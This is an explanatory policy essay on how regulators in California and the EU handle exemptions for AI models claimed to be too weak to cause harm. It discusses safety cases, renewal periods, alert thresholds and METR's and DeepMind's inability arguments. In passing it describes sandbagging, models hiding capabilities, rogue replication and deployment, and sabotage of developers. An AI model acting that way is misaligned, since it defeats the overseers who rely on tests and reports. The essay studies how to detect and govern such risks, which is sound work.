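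An "unreasonable" exemption gave no protection. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk, or a foreseeable weakness in its tests, that led it to the wrong conclusion about its model. The California Legislature defined a problem as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised standards or testing body, had identified it by the time of release. This was a good rule because it obliged every exempt developer to keep up with the best testing in the field rather than rely on its own.

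But the rule depended only on what people knew by the release date. If better scaffolding invented a year later made an exempt model dangerous, the exemption would presumably have stood, because the developer had not been unreasonable and the 30 days for reporting an error had passed. Developers had a general duty to re-evaluate capabilities and safeguards periodically, but the bill did not connect this duty to the loss of an exemption, and exemptions had no expiry date.

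The June text of the bill would still have required developers of exempt models to report safety incidents within 72 hours, such as a model behaving dangerously on its own, although the privacy committee described exempt models as free from all of the bill's later requirements. The duty did not cover theft of an exempt model's weights. This exception follows from the inability claim, because if the claim is true, the theft endangers nobody.

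### The deletion and the veto

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In June 2024 it reached the Assembly privacy committee, whose amendments removed the exemption. The California Legislature's committee analysis gives two reasons for removing it.

The first objection came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. It argued that a developer had to decide whether its model qualified for exemption before training it, but could not know without training and testing it. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop anyone from training frontier models. This misdescribes the bill. As the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) had explained in April, a developer that could not clear its model in advance could still train it under safeguards and test it afterwards. The Chamber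 was right only that a company at the frontier would have had to start with the full duties, because there was no stronger model to compare its own with.

The committee's second reason was one of principle. The bill was based on the assumption that advanced models above a certain amount of computation were inherently risky, so it made "little sense" to exempt some of them completely. Yet the committee accepted in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 FLOP "may end up being completely harmless", and that in five years it might be pointless to test them rigorously. Its answer was to let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold starting in 2027. This is a reasonable alternative to exemptions and spares the regulator from reviewing individual arguments, but a threshold can't separate a dangerous model from a harmless one trained with the same amount of computation.

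One AI safety researcher who supported the bill objected that the deletion would make compliance more expensive without improving safety. He thought the first models above the threshold would probably not be hazardous, so exemptions would have been common. Developers could still argue in their risk assessments that a model was too weak to do harm, but they would also have to meet the bill's other requirements. The cost would fall hardest on companies behind the frontier, which could no longer claim an exemption before training by pointing to a stronger model.

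Under the amended bill, the developer of a supposedly weak model still had to assess its risks, certify compliance every year and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. This effort is wasted if the model really is weak, so the objection seems right about the burden. But it may be how somebody discovers that a model everyone thought was weak is not. Whether the deletion made anyone safer therefore depends on how often developers would have wrongly judged their models exempt.

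Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Keeping the exemption in the bill would not have met this objection, because the exemption could only remove models from the bill's coverage.

### How a provider argues its way out in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP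 has them.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Under Article 52(2), the provider can include arguments for an exception, and the Commission expects it to supply the evidence.

Providers plan their computation in advance, so the two weeks may begin before training does, and the provider may have no model to test when it makes its case. The guidelines therefore accept forecast benchmark results as well as actual ones. A provider might train several small models, see how their scores rise with computation, and extrapolate to the planned size. The Commission also strongly advises providers to submit other details that bear on the model's abilities, such as its architecture, its training data and the tools it is expected to use. The Assembly committee had objected to California's exemption partly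 because a developer could not assess a model that did not yet exist. The Commission handles the same difficulty by accepting predictions and requiring the provider to come back if the facts change substantially.

The Commission then asks whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, so a provider whose evidence leaves the matter balanced would lose. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider has an easier case for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 9 × 10^25.

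However, the provider only has to make manifest that its model is not among the most advanced, which may be quite easy. A mid-ranking model's published scores may be enough. The evidence named in the guidelines does not include the results of experts trying to fine-tune dangerous abilities into the model. A provider could therefore meet the European standard with much less than an inability safety case, because the provider does not have to describe an attack, design proxy tasks for it or show that the elicitation was adequate.

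A second kind of argument comes closer to a real inability case. A provider can accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. The European Commission does not let providers base this argument on mitigations, such as training the model to refuse or filtering what users ask, whether in place or planned. It reasons that a model with mitigations still poses the risks, and that the provider must continue to manage them. Inability arguments likewise do not rely on mitigations. The Commission's guidelines give no example of a second-kind argument that would succeed.

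### What happens while the Commission decides, and afterwards

A provider's duties begin when the model meets the condition, and arguing for an exemption does not suspend them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it tells the provider so. A provider therefore cannot delay its duties by submitting a hopeless argument. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and a slow decision makes the exemption less useful, because the model might be close to retirement before its provider gets any relief. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. It must give reasons whichever way it decides.

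After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if any fact behind the decision is about to change substantially, or if it learns that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its acceptance. It can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, even if it accepted the provider's arguments earlier. Providers can ask for a designation to be reassessed after six months if they have new reasons. The guidelines describe no such reassessment for a model classified under the presumption.

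Re-notification works well for changes that the provider makes itself. The Commission treats all later training by the provider as part of the same model's life, so a provider cannot get a weak early version accepted and then strengthen it without telling the Commission. Changes by outsiders are harder to catch. According to the European Commission's summary of the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A hobbyist who uses a tiny fraction of that computation to give an open-weight model a dangerous skill has no duty to tell anyone, and the original provider may never find out.

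The AI Act excuses many providers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, but not if the model has systemic risk. A provider that successfully argues that its open-weight model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class may therefore avoid the documentation duty as well as the duties specific to that class. The Commission would then know less about a model that anyone can copy and alter, although the provider would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

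### The position in late 2026

These rules mattered less in their first year because the Commission could not yet enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate providers, order changes and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

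The European Commission approved the guidelines in July 2025. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's page on Article 52, updated in July 2026 for a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, shows no changes to the article and still refers to guidelines with the same title. No revised version is known.

The threshold also appears to be unchanged. The Commission must adjust it when changes in technology make this necessary. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, however, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. No later amendment has come to light.

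No published decision under Article 52(2) has clarified how obvious "manifestly" has to be in practice. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require anyone to publish the arguments that kept a model off it. If the Commission accepts a provider's case, outsiders may have no chance to point out flaws in it.

### Weaker than what?

A model counted as weak under California's bill if it could not help cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Under the AI Act, the main test is whether a model matches the best models of its time, and the European Commission says it expects that level to change.

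The earlier example of 50 hacking challenges illustrates the consequence. Apprentices solved 20 on average, and the developer treated that score as the threshold for danger. Suppose that two models, released two years apart, each solve 20. When the first is released, the best model in the world solves 22, so the first is among the most advanced. When the second is released, the best model solves 48, and the second model's provider can fairly say that it is nowhere near the frontier. The second model may therefore escape the duties, although it is just as useful to an attacker as the first.

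The relative test can also err in the opposite direction, by covering harmless models. Even if every model is harmless, the best ones still match "the most advanced models". In 2019 that phrase would have described GPT-2, which Clymer and colleagues think unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The compute threshold would have exempted GPT-2 in practice, but only because developers used far less computation then.

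The relative test has a sensible defence. An attacker who can get a much better model gains little from a worse one, and by the time better models are available, network defenders have better tools too. A regulator with a few dozen staff can also do its job only if the class of regulated models stays small, and a moving standard keeps it small.

This argument assumes that attackers can use the best models as freely as weaker ones, but often they can't. A company that runs a leading model on its own servers can monitor users and block dangerous requests, while a weaker open-weight model has no such protection. For many attackers, the relevant comparison is with the best model they can use without restrictions, which may well be the one whose provider wants the exemption. The argument that defences have improved is stronger, but defences only help once people install them, and a power company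 may run old software for years.

California's standard was also partly relative. A capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without access to a covered model, meaning one above the bill's threshold. In June the legislature narrowed the comparison to covered models that did not qualify for the exemption. After that, help an attacker could already get from exempt models no longer counted against a new model. This is reasonable if the exempt models are harmless. But if a dangerous model was exempted and nobody noticed, the developer of an equally dangerous successor could argue that the new model made the harm no easier to cause.

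An absolute standard is harder to apply, because someone has to decide how much ability is too much and test for it. As models improve, more of them will exceed that limit, and eventually few new models above the compute threshold could qualify for the exemption. That is the right result if the exemption is meant to make duties follow danger, though developers might see it as losing the exemption. Under a relative standard, the share of exempt models could stay the same or grow even as those models became steadily more dangerous.

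### Lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice also gives some relief to models that remain in the systemic-risk class. Providers can choose to follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this relief, and Meta did not sign any of it.

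Under that chapter, a company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, such as one already found acceptable in a full risk assessment. The company has to know the reference model well, and it automatically meets this condition if it developed that model itself. It makes the comparison separately for each risk. It must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. The company must also know of no other difference, such as in tools or safeguards, that would increase the risk, and it has to leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know.

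The company gets only modest relief. It does not need independent outside evaluators or have to send the authorities regular updates of its report on the model, but it must still assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. A separate rule exempts a model from the Code's security measures if it is less capable than some model whose weights are public, since a thief could download the more capable model instead.

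Because the company compares risks one by one, it cannot hide a dangerous speciality behind a mediocre overall score as easily as a Californian developer can. But a model can be "similarly safe" and still have dangerous abilities. The reference model may have passed its assessment because it reliably refuses dangerous requests, and a new model with the same abilities and refusals would then qualify too. That is acceptable for a relief that leaves most duties in place, but it would be a poor basis for a full exemption, which has to remain justified after someone has trained the refusals away.

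Of the two full exemptions, the European one has the better procedure, because a public authority decides before the duties end and can later reverse its decision. The test in California's bill was better because it concerned the harm itself and included what experts could do with the model once its safeguards were removed. A legislature could combine the European procedure with the Californian test, though it would need a regulator with enough staff and skill to judge a real inability case.

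| | SB 1047, June 2024 text | AI Act, Article 52(2) | Code of Practice, "similarly safe or safer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, which certifies the basis under penalty of perjury | The European Commission | The company that signed the Code |
| Standard of proof | Reasonable assurance that the model has no hazardous capability and will not come close, allowing for a margin and later modification | Arguments that manifestly call into question the presumption that the model matches the most advanced | For each risk, no new route to harm, no higher benchmark scores than the reference model and no known difference that raises the risk |
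| Timing | Before training by comparison with a cleared model, or after training on test results | With the notification, possibly before training; duties continue until the Commission accepts | When the company assesses the model's risks |
| Effect of an error | No breach if the developer acted in good faith, reports within 30 days of the end of training and stops operating the model; no protection if the exemption was unreasonable | The Commission can reverse its decision, and the duties return | The company has to apply the measures it skipped |
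| What ends the relief | No expiry date; an unreasonable exemption never removed the duties | A substantial change in the facts, faulty information or a later designation | Loss of the reference model's status, after which the company has six months to find another or apply the full measures |

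## The case for a permission that expires

California's exemption had no expiry date, and Europe's lasts until the Commission learns that the facts have changed. A regulator could instead give the power-grid developer a permission that ends on a fixed date and covers only one use of one version of the model. The model's failure at hacking exercises is fairly good evidence of what people can do with it this month, but weaker evidence of what they could do next spring, when they will have better tools. An end date lets the regulator act on the evidence while it is current and reassess the model later.

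Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024 that the first safety cases for advanced AI would rely on inability, because developers already had tests for dangerous abilities and knew much less about proving that safeguards work. They did not expect this to last, because models that keep improving eventually pass the capability thresholds, and developers then need another argument. On this view, an inability argument can be sound at first and later become unsound, and the regulator has to find out when that happens.

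Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already faced this difficulty. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic expects the same shift across the industry. It says the case that a model won't sabotage its developer may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", but will later need monitoring and evidence about how the model tends to behave.

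An exemption that expires requires the developer to show that the argument for it still holds. The developer is better placed to do this than the regulator, because it has the model, the test results and the staff who ran the tests. If the exemption were permanent, the regulator would have to notice that the argument had failed.

### What the permission covers

A regulator can tell whether a permission still applies only if the permission specifies exactly what it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case state its "validity boundaries", meaning the model version, the setting and the capability thresholds outside which the case no longer holds. Buhl and colleagues also want a list of which changes the case already allows for and which would require an update.

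The power-grid developer's permission might last until 31 March and cover version 2.1 of the model, running on the developer's own servers, with web search but without the ability to run code. If the developer lets users run code with the model in January, it needs a new permission then.

Developers and their customers will want wider terms than this. Buhl and colleagues point out that society also gains when a safety case covers more uses. But every extra use needs its own evidence, so a narrow permission is easier to justify. It also avoids the difficulty that Barrett and colleagues had in reusing Google DeepMind's case elsewhere.

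### Calendar dates

A renewal date works even if nobody has noticed a change. The model might stay the same while users find better prompts and write better software around it. No single improvement would prompt anyone to reopen the case, but after six months the developer has to repeat the tests with whatever methods people have found by then.

An expiry date doesn't protect against a sudden change the week after renewal, however, and shortening the interval can make the tests worse. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for tests every three months. Anthropic later disclosed that it had finished one round three days late because its staff wanted more time to improve elicitation. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best.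 Careless elicitation lowers the score, and a developer making an inability case hopes for a low score. A regulator that demands tests too often may therefore get less reliable evidence that seems to support the developer's case more strongly.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also sets a six-month interval. Signatories must send the authorities an updated report at least that often for models that are among their most capable on the market, unless nothing about the model has changed since the last report. This exception makes sense for a report on the company's own work, but it defeats the main purpose of a renewal date for an inability finding, because an unchanged model can become more useful to attackers.

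The regulator must also decide what happens if the date passes without a decision. The exemption could continue until the regulator ends it, or it could lapse and the duties return until the regulator renews it. This choice would matter because the Commission's 36 evaluators would often be late. Lapsing is the better default, since wrongly refusing an exemption usually does less harm than wrongly granting one. The regulator could still give a short extension to developers who apply on time.

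### Changes that force an early renewal

The developer may retrain its model, connect it to new tools or offer it to more people long before the renewal date. A trigger is a condition in the permission that requires a new assessment after such a change. One trigger in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is further training that uses more than 10 per cent of the original computation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) combined a trigger of this kind with a time limit. It required a new full assessment if a model had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute is the amount of training computation, adjusted for better methods. If a company doubles its computation and gets twice as much out of each operation, effective compute rises fourfold. The policy included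 the time limit because nobody had a good measure of how much improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation added.

Anthropic replaced this rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a new model. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The regular reports still follow a fixed schedule, but Anthropic now uses its own judgment, rather than the fourfold figure, to decide when a model needs further analysis.

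Google DeepMind also dropped its numerical targets for how often to test. In its first framework, in 2024, it aimed to run tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the 2025 versions, it promises only regular testing.

There are good reasons to drop the numbers. A model can become much better at hacking without a fourfold increase in anything, and a company watching only one number may stop paying attention to the rest. The research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, defended the rewrite more broadly, on the grounds that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. But that defence applies to a voluntary policy. A regulator can enforce a number more easily than "significantly more capable" when the company that wants the exemption decides what the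 phrase means. A permission could combine a fixed limit on added training with a duty to report anything else that might matter.

The Code of Practice has a useful list of what else might matter. A company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think its justification has been materially undermined, for example by further training, new tools, more computation while the model is answering, a change in how people use the model, or serious incidents. Better test methods also count, which is important because they can cast doubt on an inability finding even if the model and its users haven't changed. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Its report must also say when the justification would no longer hold, so outsiders can know in advance what would reopen the case.

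Triggers work best for things the developer does itself. If someone fine-tunes a copy of the model in private, or writes a much better hacking tool and keeps it secret, the developer will not know to report it. Small changes can also add up. A developer that adds 9 per cent more training after each renewal would never exceed a 10 per cent limit, so the limit should apply to all training since the last full set of tests.

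### Alert thresholds

An alert threshold is a score, set below the dangerous level, at which the developer has to act. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds so that a model triggers the alert if it might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for hacking. DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level, but sped up its work on safeguards in response to the alert.

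In the invented test with 50 hacking challenges, apprentices solved 20 and the model, working as an agent, solved 9. If the regulator sets the alert at 14 and requires tests every six months, a model that scores 13 triggers no alert. The gap of 7 between 13 and 20 then has to cover any error in the test and everything people learn to do with the model in the next six months. If recent models of this kind have gained 10 points in six months, the alert is too high, and the regulator should lower it or require more frequent tests.

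The threshold therefore depends on a forecast of progress, which developers have found difficult to make. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective compute. The company later admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish this buffer, because it had no technique that could predict one with confidence. It used rough estimates instead and thought the risk was small while abilities were rising smoothly. An ability that appears suddenly would take the model from below the alert level to above the danger level between two tests.

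Like any safety margin, an alert covers only what the test measures. A model might stay at 13 on the hacking challenges while getting much better at writing emails that trick power-company staff into giving up their passwords. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds conservatively to allow for improvements that outsiders don't disclose, but this helps only if those improvements are in the tested skill.

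### Monitoring that can break a claim

Developers can also look for evidence between tests. The hacking template already relies on monitoring, revision and emergency shutdown to deal with novel attacks (evidence E2.1 to E2.3 in Goemans and colleagues). The developer monitors its own model and attacks elsewhere, and much of the information about those attacks comes from government agencies and from groups in which companies share news of them. The developer also writes protocols for revision and emergency shutdown in advance.

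An expiring permission needs these measures for familiar attacks as well. The developer can watch public leaderboards for hacking agents, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, to see whether others are getting better results from similar models. If a hobbyist's new software doubles another model's score, the power-grid developer shouldn't wait until March to try it on its own model.

A "dynamic safety case" connects this sort of information directly to the argument. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed the idea for advanced AI in 2024, adapting methods from self-driving cars and using the hacking template as their example. The developer attaches measurements, called safety performance indicators, to individual claims. When a measurement passes its limit, software marks the claim as doubtful, along with the broader claims that depend on it. Lee and colleagues describe a similar pattern in 2026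 and add that each piece of evidence should carry a date and a link to earlier versions of the system.

In the power-grid case, one claim is that the model does not raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level. The developer might link this claim to the best publicly reported score from a similar model with new tools. If that score reaches 14, the software flags the claim and the developer has to rerun its own tests. Without the link, an engineer might read about a new tool and not realise that the company's exemption depended on nobody having built it.

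The system can only react to what someone measures and reports. If a state trains a stolen copy on its secret collection of software flaws, the results will not appear in any public league table. Indicators that have not been triggered may also reassure people about an argument that was wrong from the start. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the initial argument still has to be right, and a red team that missed a method of attack would probably not have set an indicator for it.

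Marking a claim as broken also has no effect by itself. The developer still has commercial reasons to wait for more data, so the permission should specify the consequences in advance. For example, the duties might return seven days after an important claim breaks, unless the developer has shown by then that it was a false alarm. The developer could keep selling the model but would have to guard the weights and report incidents while it repaired the argument.

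### Two arguments about the near future

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, made two inability arguments in 2025 that extended beyond the model it had tested. Both concerned OpenAI models and covered the same two dangers. The first danger was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as productive or otherwise sets off a rapid rise in capabilities. The second was rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources to run independently of humans.

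In its evaluation of GPT-5, published in August 2025, METR concluded that further "incremental development" was very unlikely to lead to either danger. The term meant improvements no larger than the step from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in design or in what the model had access to. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR also used AI to check GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist.

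The finding had no expiry date. It held until OpenAI's models improved by more than a certain amount, so a regulator would have had to test later models to learn whether the finding still covered them. METR recognised that this was circular and said it would define future claims by time or training resources.

METR's November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered the next six months. Its argument uses the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model can complete at a stated success rate. METR estimated that the model had a 50% success rate on tasks that take skilled humans 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

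METR then projected this figure forward to April 2026. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's horizon and how fast OpenAI's models had been improving. It moved the starting point back by 60 days in case OpenAI had a similar model privately before the release. Its worst case was the value that only 2.5 per cent of the projections exceeded, 13 hours 25 minutes, which is about five times the measured horizon. METR thought that most reasonable methods would give a figure below 20 hours.

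METR had to argue that a model at the 20-hour level still couldn't do the harm. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do nearly all of a programmer's work without supervision, because people who spend even a tenth of the original time checking the code can't work more than ten times as fast. METR expected models to need more checking than that, since they would still fail many long tasks. Rogue replication would require a model to work reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. Agents also tended to do worse in practice than on tests. Some that solved hour-long programming problems made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

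This is a better basis for a temporary permission than a low score alone, because METR gave a period, a limit and reasons why the limit was safe. But the conclusion held only if no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computation broke the trend. METR also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI that it had not trained the model to hide its abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR sent OpenAI a draft about ten days after first getting access. Two days before sending it, METR learned that a bug might have affected the model it was testing.

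The worst case was also less extreme than it sounds. If METR had counted successful cheating on the tests as success and removed seven faulty tasks, its estimate for the existing model would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours, which already exceeds the worst case for April. METR had good reasons not to count cheating, and 17.4 hours is still below 20 hours. But a regulator should check how the upper limit changes under other reasonable choices before setting an expiry date.

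The forecast would have been difficult to check with the same tests. METR estimated the longest horizon its tasks could properly measure by combining the best result any agent had achieved on each task. The estimate was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. A model near the 20-hour limit might have been beyond that range, so renewal in May 2026 would have required new, harder tests.

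By the end of the six months, METR had also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report March - June 2026* concluded that agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. The November finding may still have been true, because starting something unnoticed inside a company is easier than acquiring and defending resources outside it. METR had also warned that AI systems might cause harm by sabotage without either of the two dangers it assessed. But a regulator that renewed the finding in May by repeating the same argument would have missed the risk that METR now considered plausible.

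Nobody was obliged to renew it, either. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives the date of METR's next report on an OpenAI model as 26 June 2026, five weeks after the six months ran out. METR had examined OpenAI from the inside in the meantime, but the company had agreed to give it access. A licensing law would have to guarantee that access.

### What the developer files

A renewal file should let the regulator see what is different since the last decision without having to compare two long documents. This is what the power-grid developer might submit in March:

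| Part of the file | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| What changed | No further training. The developer wants to let users run code with the model. A public toolkit for building hacking agents appeared in January. |
| Tests rerun | The original 50 challenges and 20 new ones, all with code execution and the January toolkit. The model solved 13 of the original 50, up from 9. |
| Defeaters reopened | "Better scaffolding may appear" reopened, because the toolkit accounts for most of the gain. "The model may be sandbagging" reviewed, with no new evidence. |
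| Who signed | The developer's chief executive and head of safety, and an outside tester who recommended three months instead of six. |

The score is still below the alert threshold of 14, but another gain of the same size would pass that threshold, so the outside tester is right to want a shorter period. The original challenges show how much has changed since last time. The new ones are needed because solutions to the old ones may be online and attackers have thought of new methods.

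The developer should also review its past judgments in each new file. Anthropic requires each Risk Report to include a review of certain decisions to use models internally since the previous report. The review covers whether those decisions still seem reasonable given what the company has learned. A regulator could ask the developer to compare the forecast in its last file with what happened. If the developer predicted a score of 10 and the model got 13, the next safety margin should be wider, even though 13 is acceptable.

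The file needs signatures because somebody has to be answerable if it is wrong. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each Risk Report. The company's board and an independent trust must also approve it if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. For a legal exemption, at least one signature should come from someone who gains nothing from the result. The file should also record that person's objections, since a regulator can learn more from an objection than from another executive's approval.

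### Will anyone read it?

Renewal could easily become a routine in which the developer copies the last file, changes the date and reruns tests that everyone knows the model will fail. A regulator with dozens of files to read would then approve them all. Buhl and colleagues warn that without a capable reviewer, errors and confirmation bias can badly distort a safety case. The risk is probably greater at the fifth renewal than at the first, because four earlier approvals make the claim look sound even if nobody examined it properly.

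Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives some support to this worry. METR (2026) reviewed the report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A regulator that checked only whether the conclusion was plausible would have approved the report and missed the weakness of the evidence.

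But METR did find the problems, and Anthropic was expected to change the report in response. Outsiders can also learn a lot from periodic reports, at least when a company's models are changing quickly and its readers include determined critics. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the periodic reports. He found almost all of the 186-page August 2026 edition meaningfully new, and some of it alarming.

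A weak model would get less of this attention. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for a review. A yearly outside check covers whether the company followed all the main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. An inability case concerns a model that is supposedly below the thresholds, so under similar rules it might never get a substantive outside review. This is a sensible use of scarce experts under a voluntary policy, but it would be a mistake for an exemption, because the regulator needs to find the models that only appear to be weak.

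The regulator can make it less useful for developers to copy their previous safety case at renewal. It could have outsiders retest a random sample of exempt models from scratch, and require every developer to rebuild its case after a few renewals instead of amending it again. It could also ask developers to state before testing which score would make them withdraw the application, which would make it harder for them to excuse a higher score afterwards.

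Reducing the number of files would also help. Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, and Buhl and colleagues think regulators could turn what they learn from safety cases into simple rules for later models of similar ability. A regulator could then renew a whole class of very weak models at once and spend its time on those near the alert threshold.

### Models that nobody can recall

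All of this assumes that something changes when the permission ends. Little changes with an open-weight model, because the developer can resume reporting incidents but can't recall the copies. The regulator therefore gains little from the expiry date beyond notice that a danger has arrived.

For this reason, Goemans and colleagues think that the safety case for an open model needs more foresight. The safety margin has to be large enough to last for as long as people might find the model useful, which could be years. A developer with a margin of 11 challenges out of 50 might reasonably get permission to offer a model on its own servers for six months, but not to publish it. The developer could first offer the model on its servers for one or two renewal periods and use the results to show how quickly the margin was shrinking.

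## The case that capability tests cannot support a licence

A regulator that grants an expiring permission assumes that the finding of inability is sound at the time. Some safety engineers doubt that tests alone could ever justify such a finding. The power-grid developer's 50 hacking challenges show only what the model did on 50 occasions. To license a model that might black out a country, the regulator needs grounds for believing that it can't do so on any occasion. In older industries, those grounds include how the company built and checked the product, as well as how the product performed.

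### What a test leaves open

A language model is a black box even to its developer, who can see its inputs and outputs but can't read its abilities from its weights. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that black-box tests can't by themselves justify deploying a system that might cause severe harm. Safety-critical industries typically expect such a system to have a failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method can show this by black-box testing alone. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion independent trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one trial a second.

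That standard suits equipment that fails occasionally, such as a valve that sticks, but it suits inability less well. If a model can't write a working ten-line program, nobody needs three billion trials to conclude that it can't write the software for a complicated attack. But this confidence comes mostly from the argument that the attack requires programming. When the connection between the test and the harm is less obvious, the case depends more on the argument linking them, which further testing can't supply.

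Feakins and colleagues object to relying on tests of the finished model. They say a safety engineer would start by identifying a hazard and trying to eliminate it. If that proved impossible, the engineer would reduce the risk, write down what remained and have a named person accept it. The power-grid developer could do some of this by removing material about grid control systems from its training data. It would then have a reason to expect the model to be ignorant of those systems, even if the tests were flawed. The model might still work out an attack from general programming knowledge, so the tests would remain necessary.

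The same paper criticises the hacking template for supporting one claim, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with evidence but no argument. The missing argument matters because the evidence is largely a plan for monitoring the model after release, which might show that the developer would notice a novel attack but can't show that there is no risk of one.

### Six reviewers and one safety case

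In April 2026, a team led by Stephen Barrett published the most thorough application of these standards to a real inability case, a review of Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that co-author Robin Bloomfield had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby.

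Assurance 2.0 aims for confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change a safety case's conclusion. Reviewers go through the argument step by step and list its defeaters (reasons to doubt it). They check any general theory it relies on, weigh the evidence for each claim, and build counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The developer must then either answer each defeater or assess the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. DeepMind listed many defeaters and said that its case would still hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was tolerable.

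Before they reached the evidence, the reviewers found problems with DeepMind's claim that the model could not cause "severe harm". DeepMind had not defined the term, and in another paper it had left it to society to set the threshold. The reviewers had to adopt their own definition, which was a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind also had not specified whether the claim concerned the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and surrounding software. The reviewers described a realistic internal system with eleven components, including the people who supervise it, and concluded that DeepMind's tests examined only one. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. The case was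 supposed to cover "immediate successors" for four months, but DeepMind gave no measurable condition that would end it sooner. During those months, the company would be trying to improve planning and situational awareness, because they make the product more useful.

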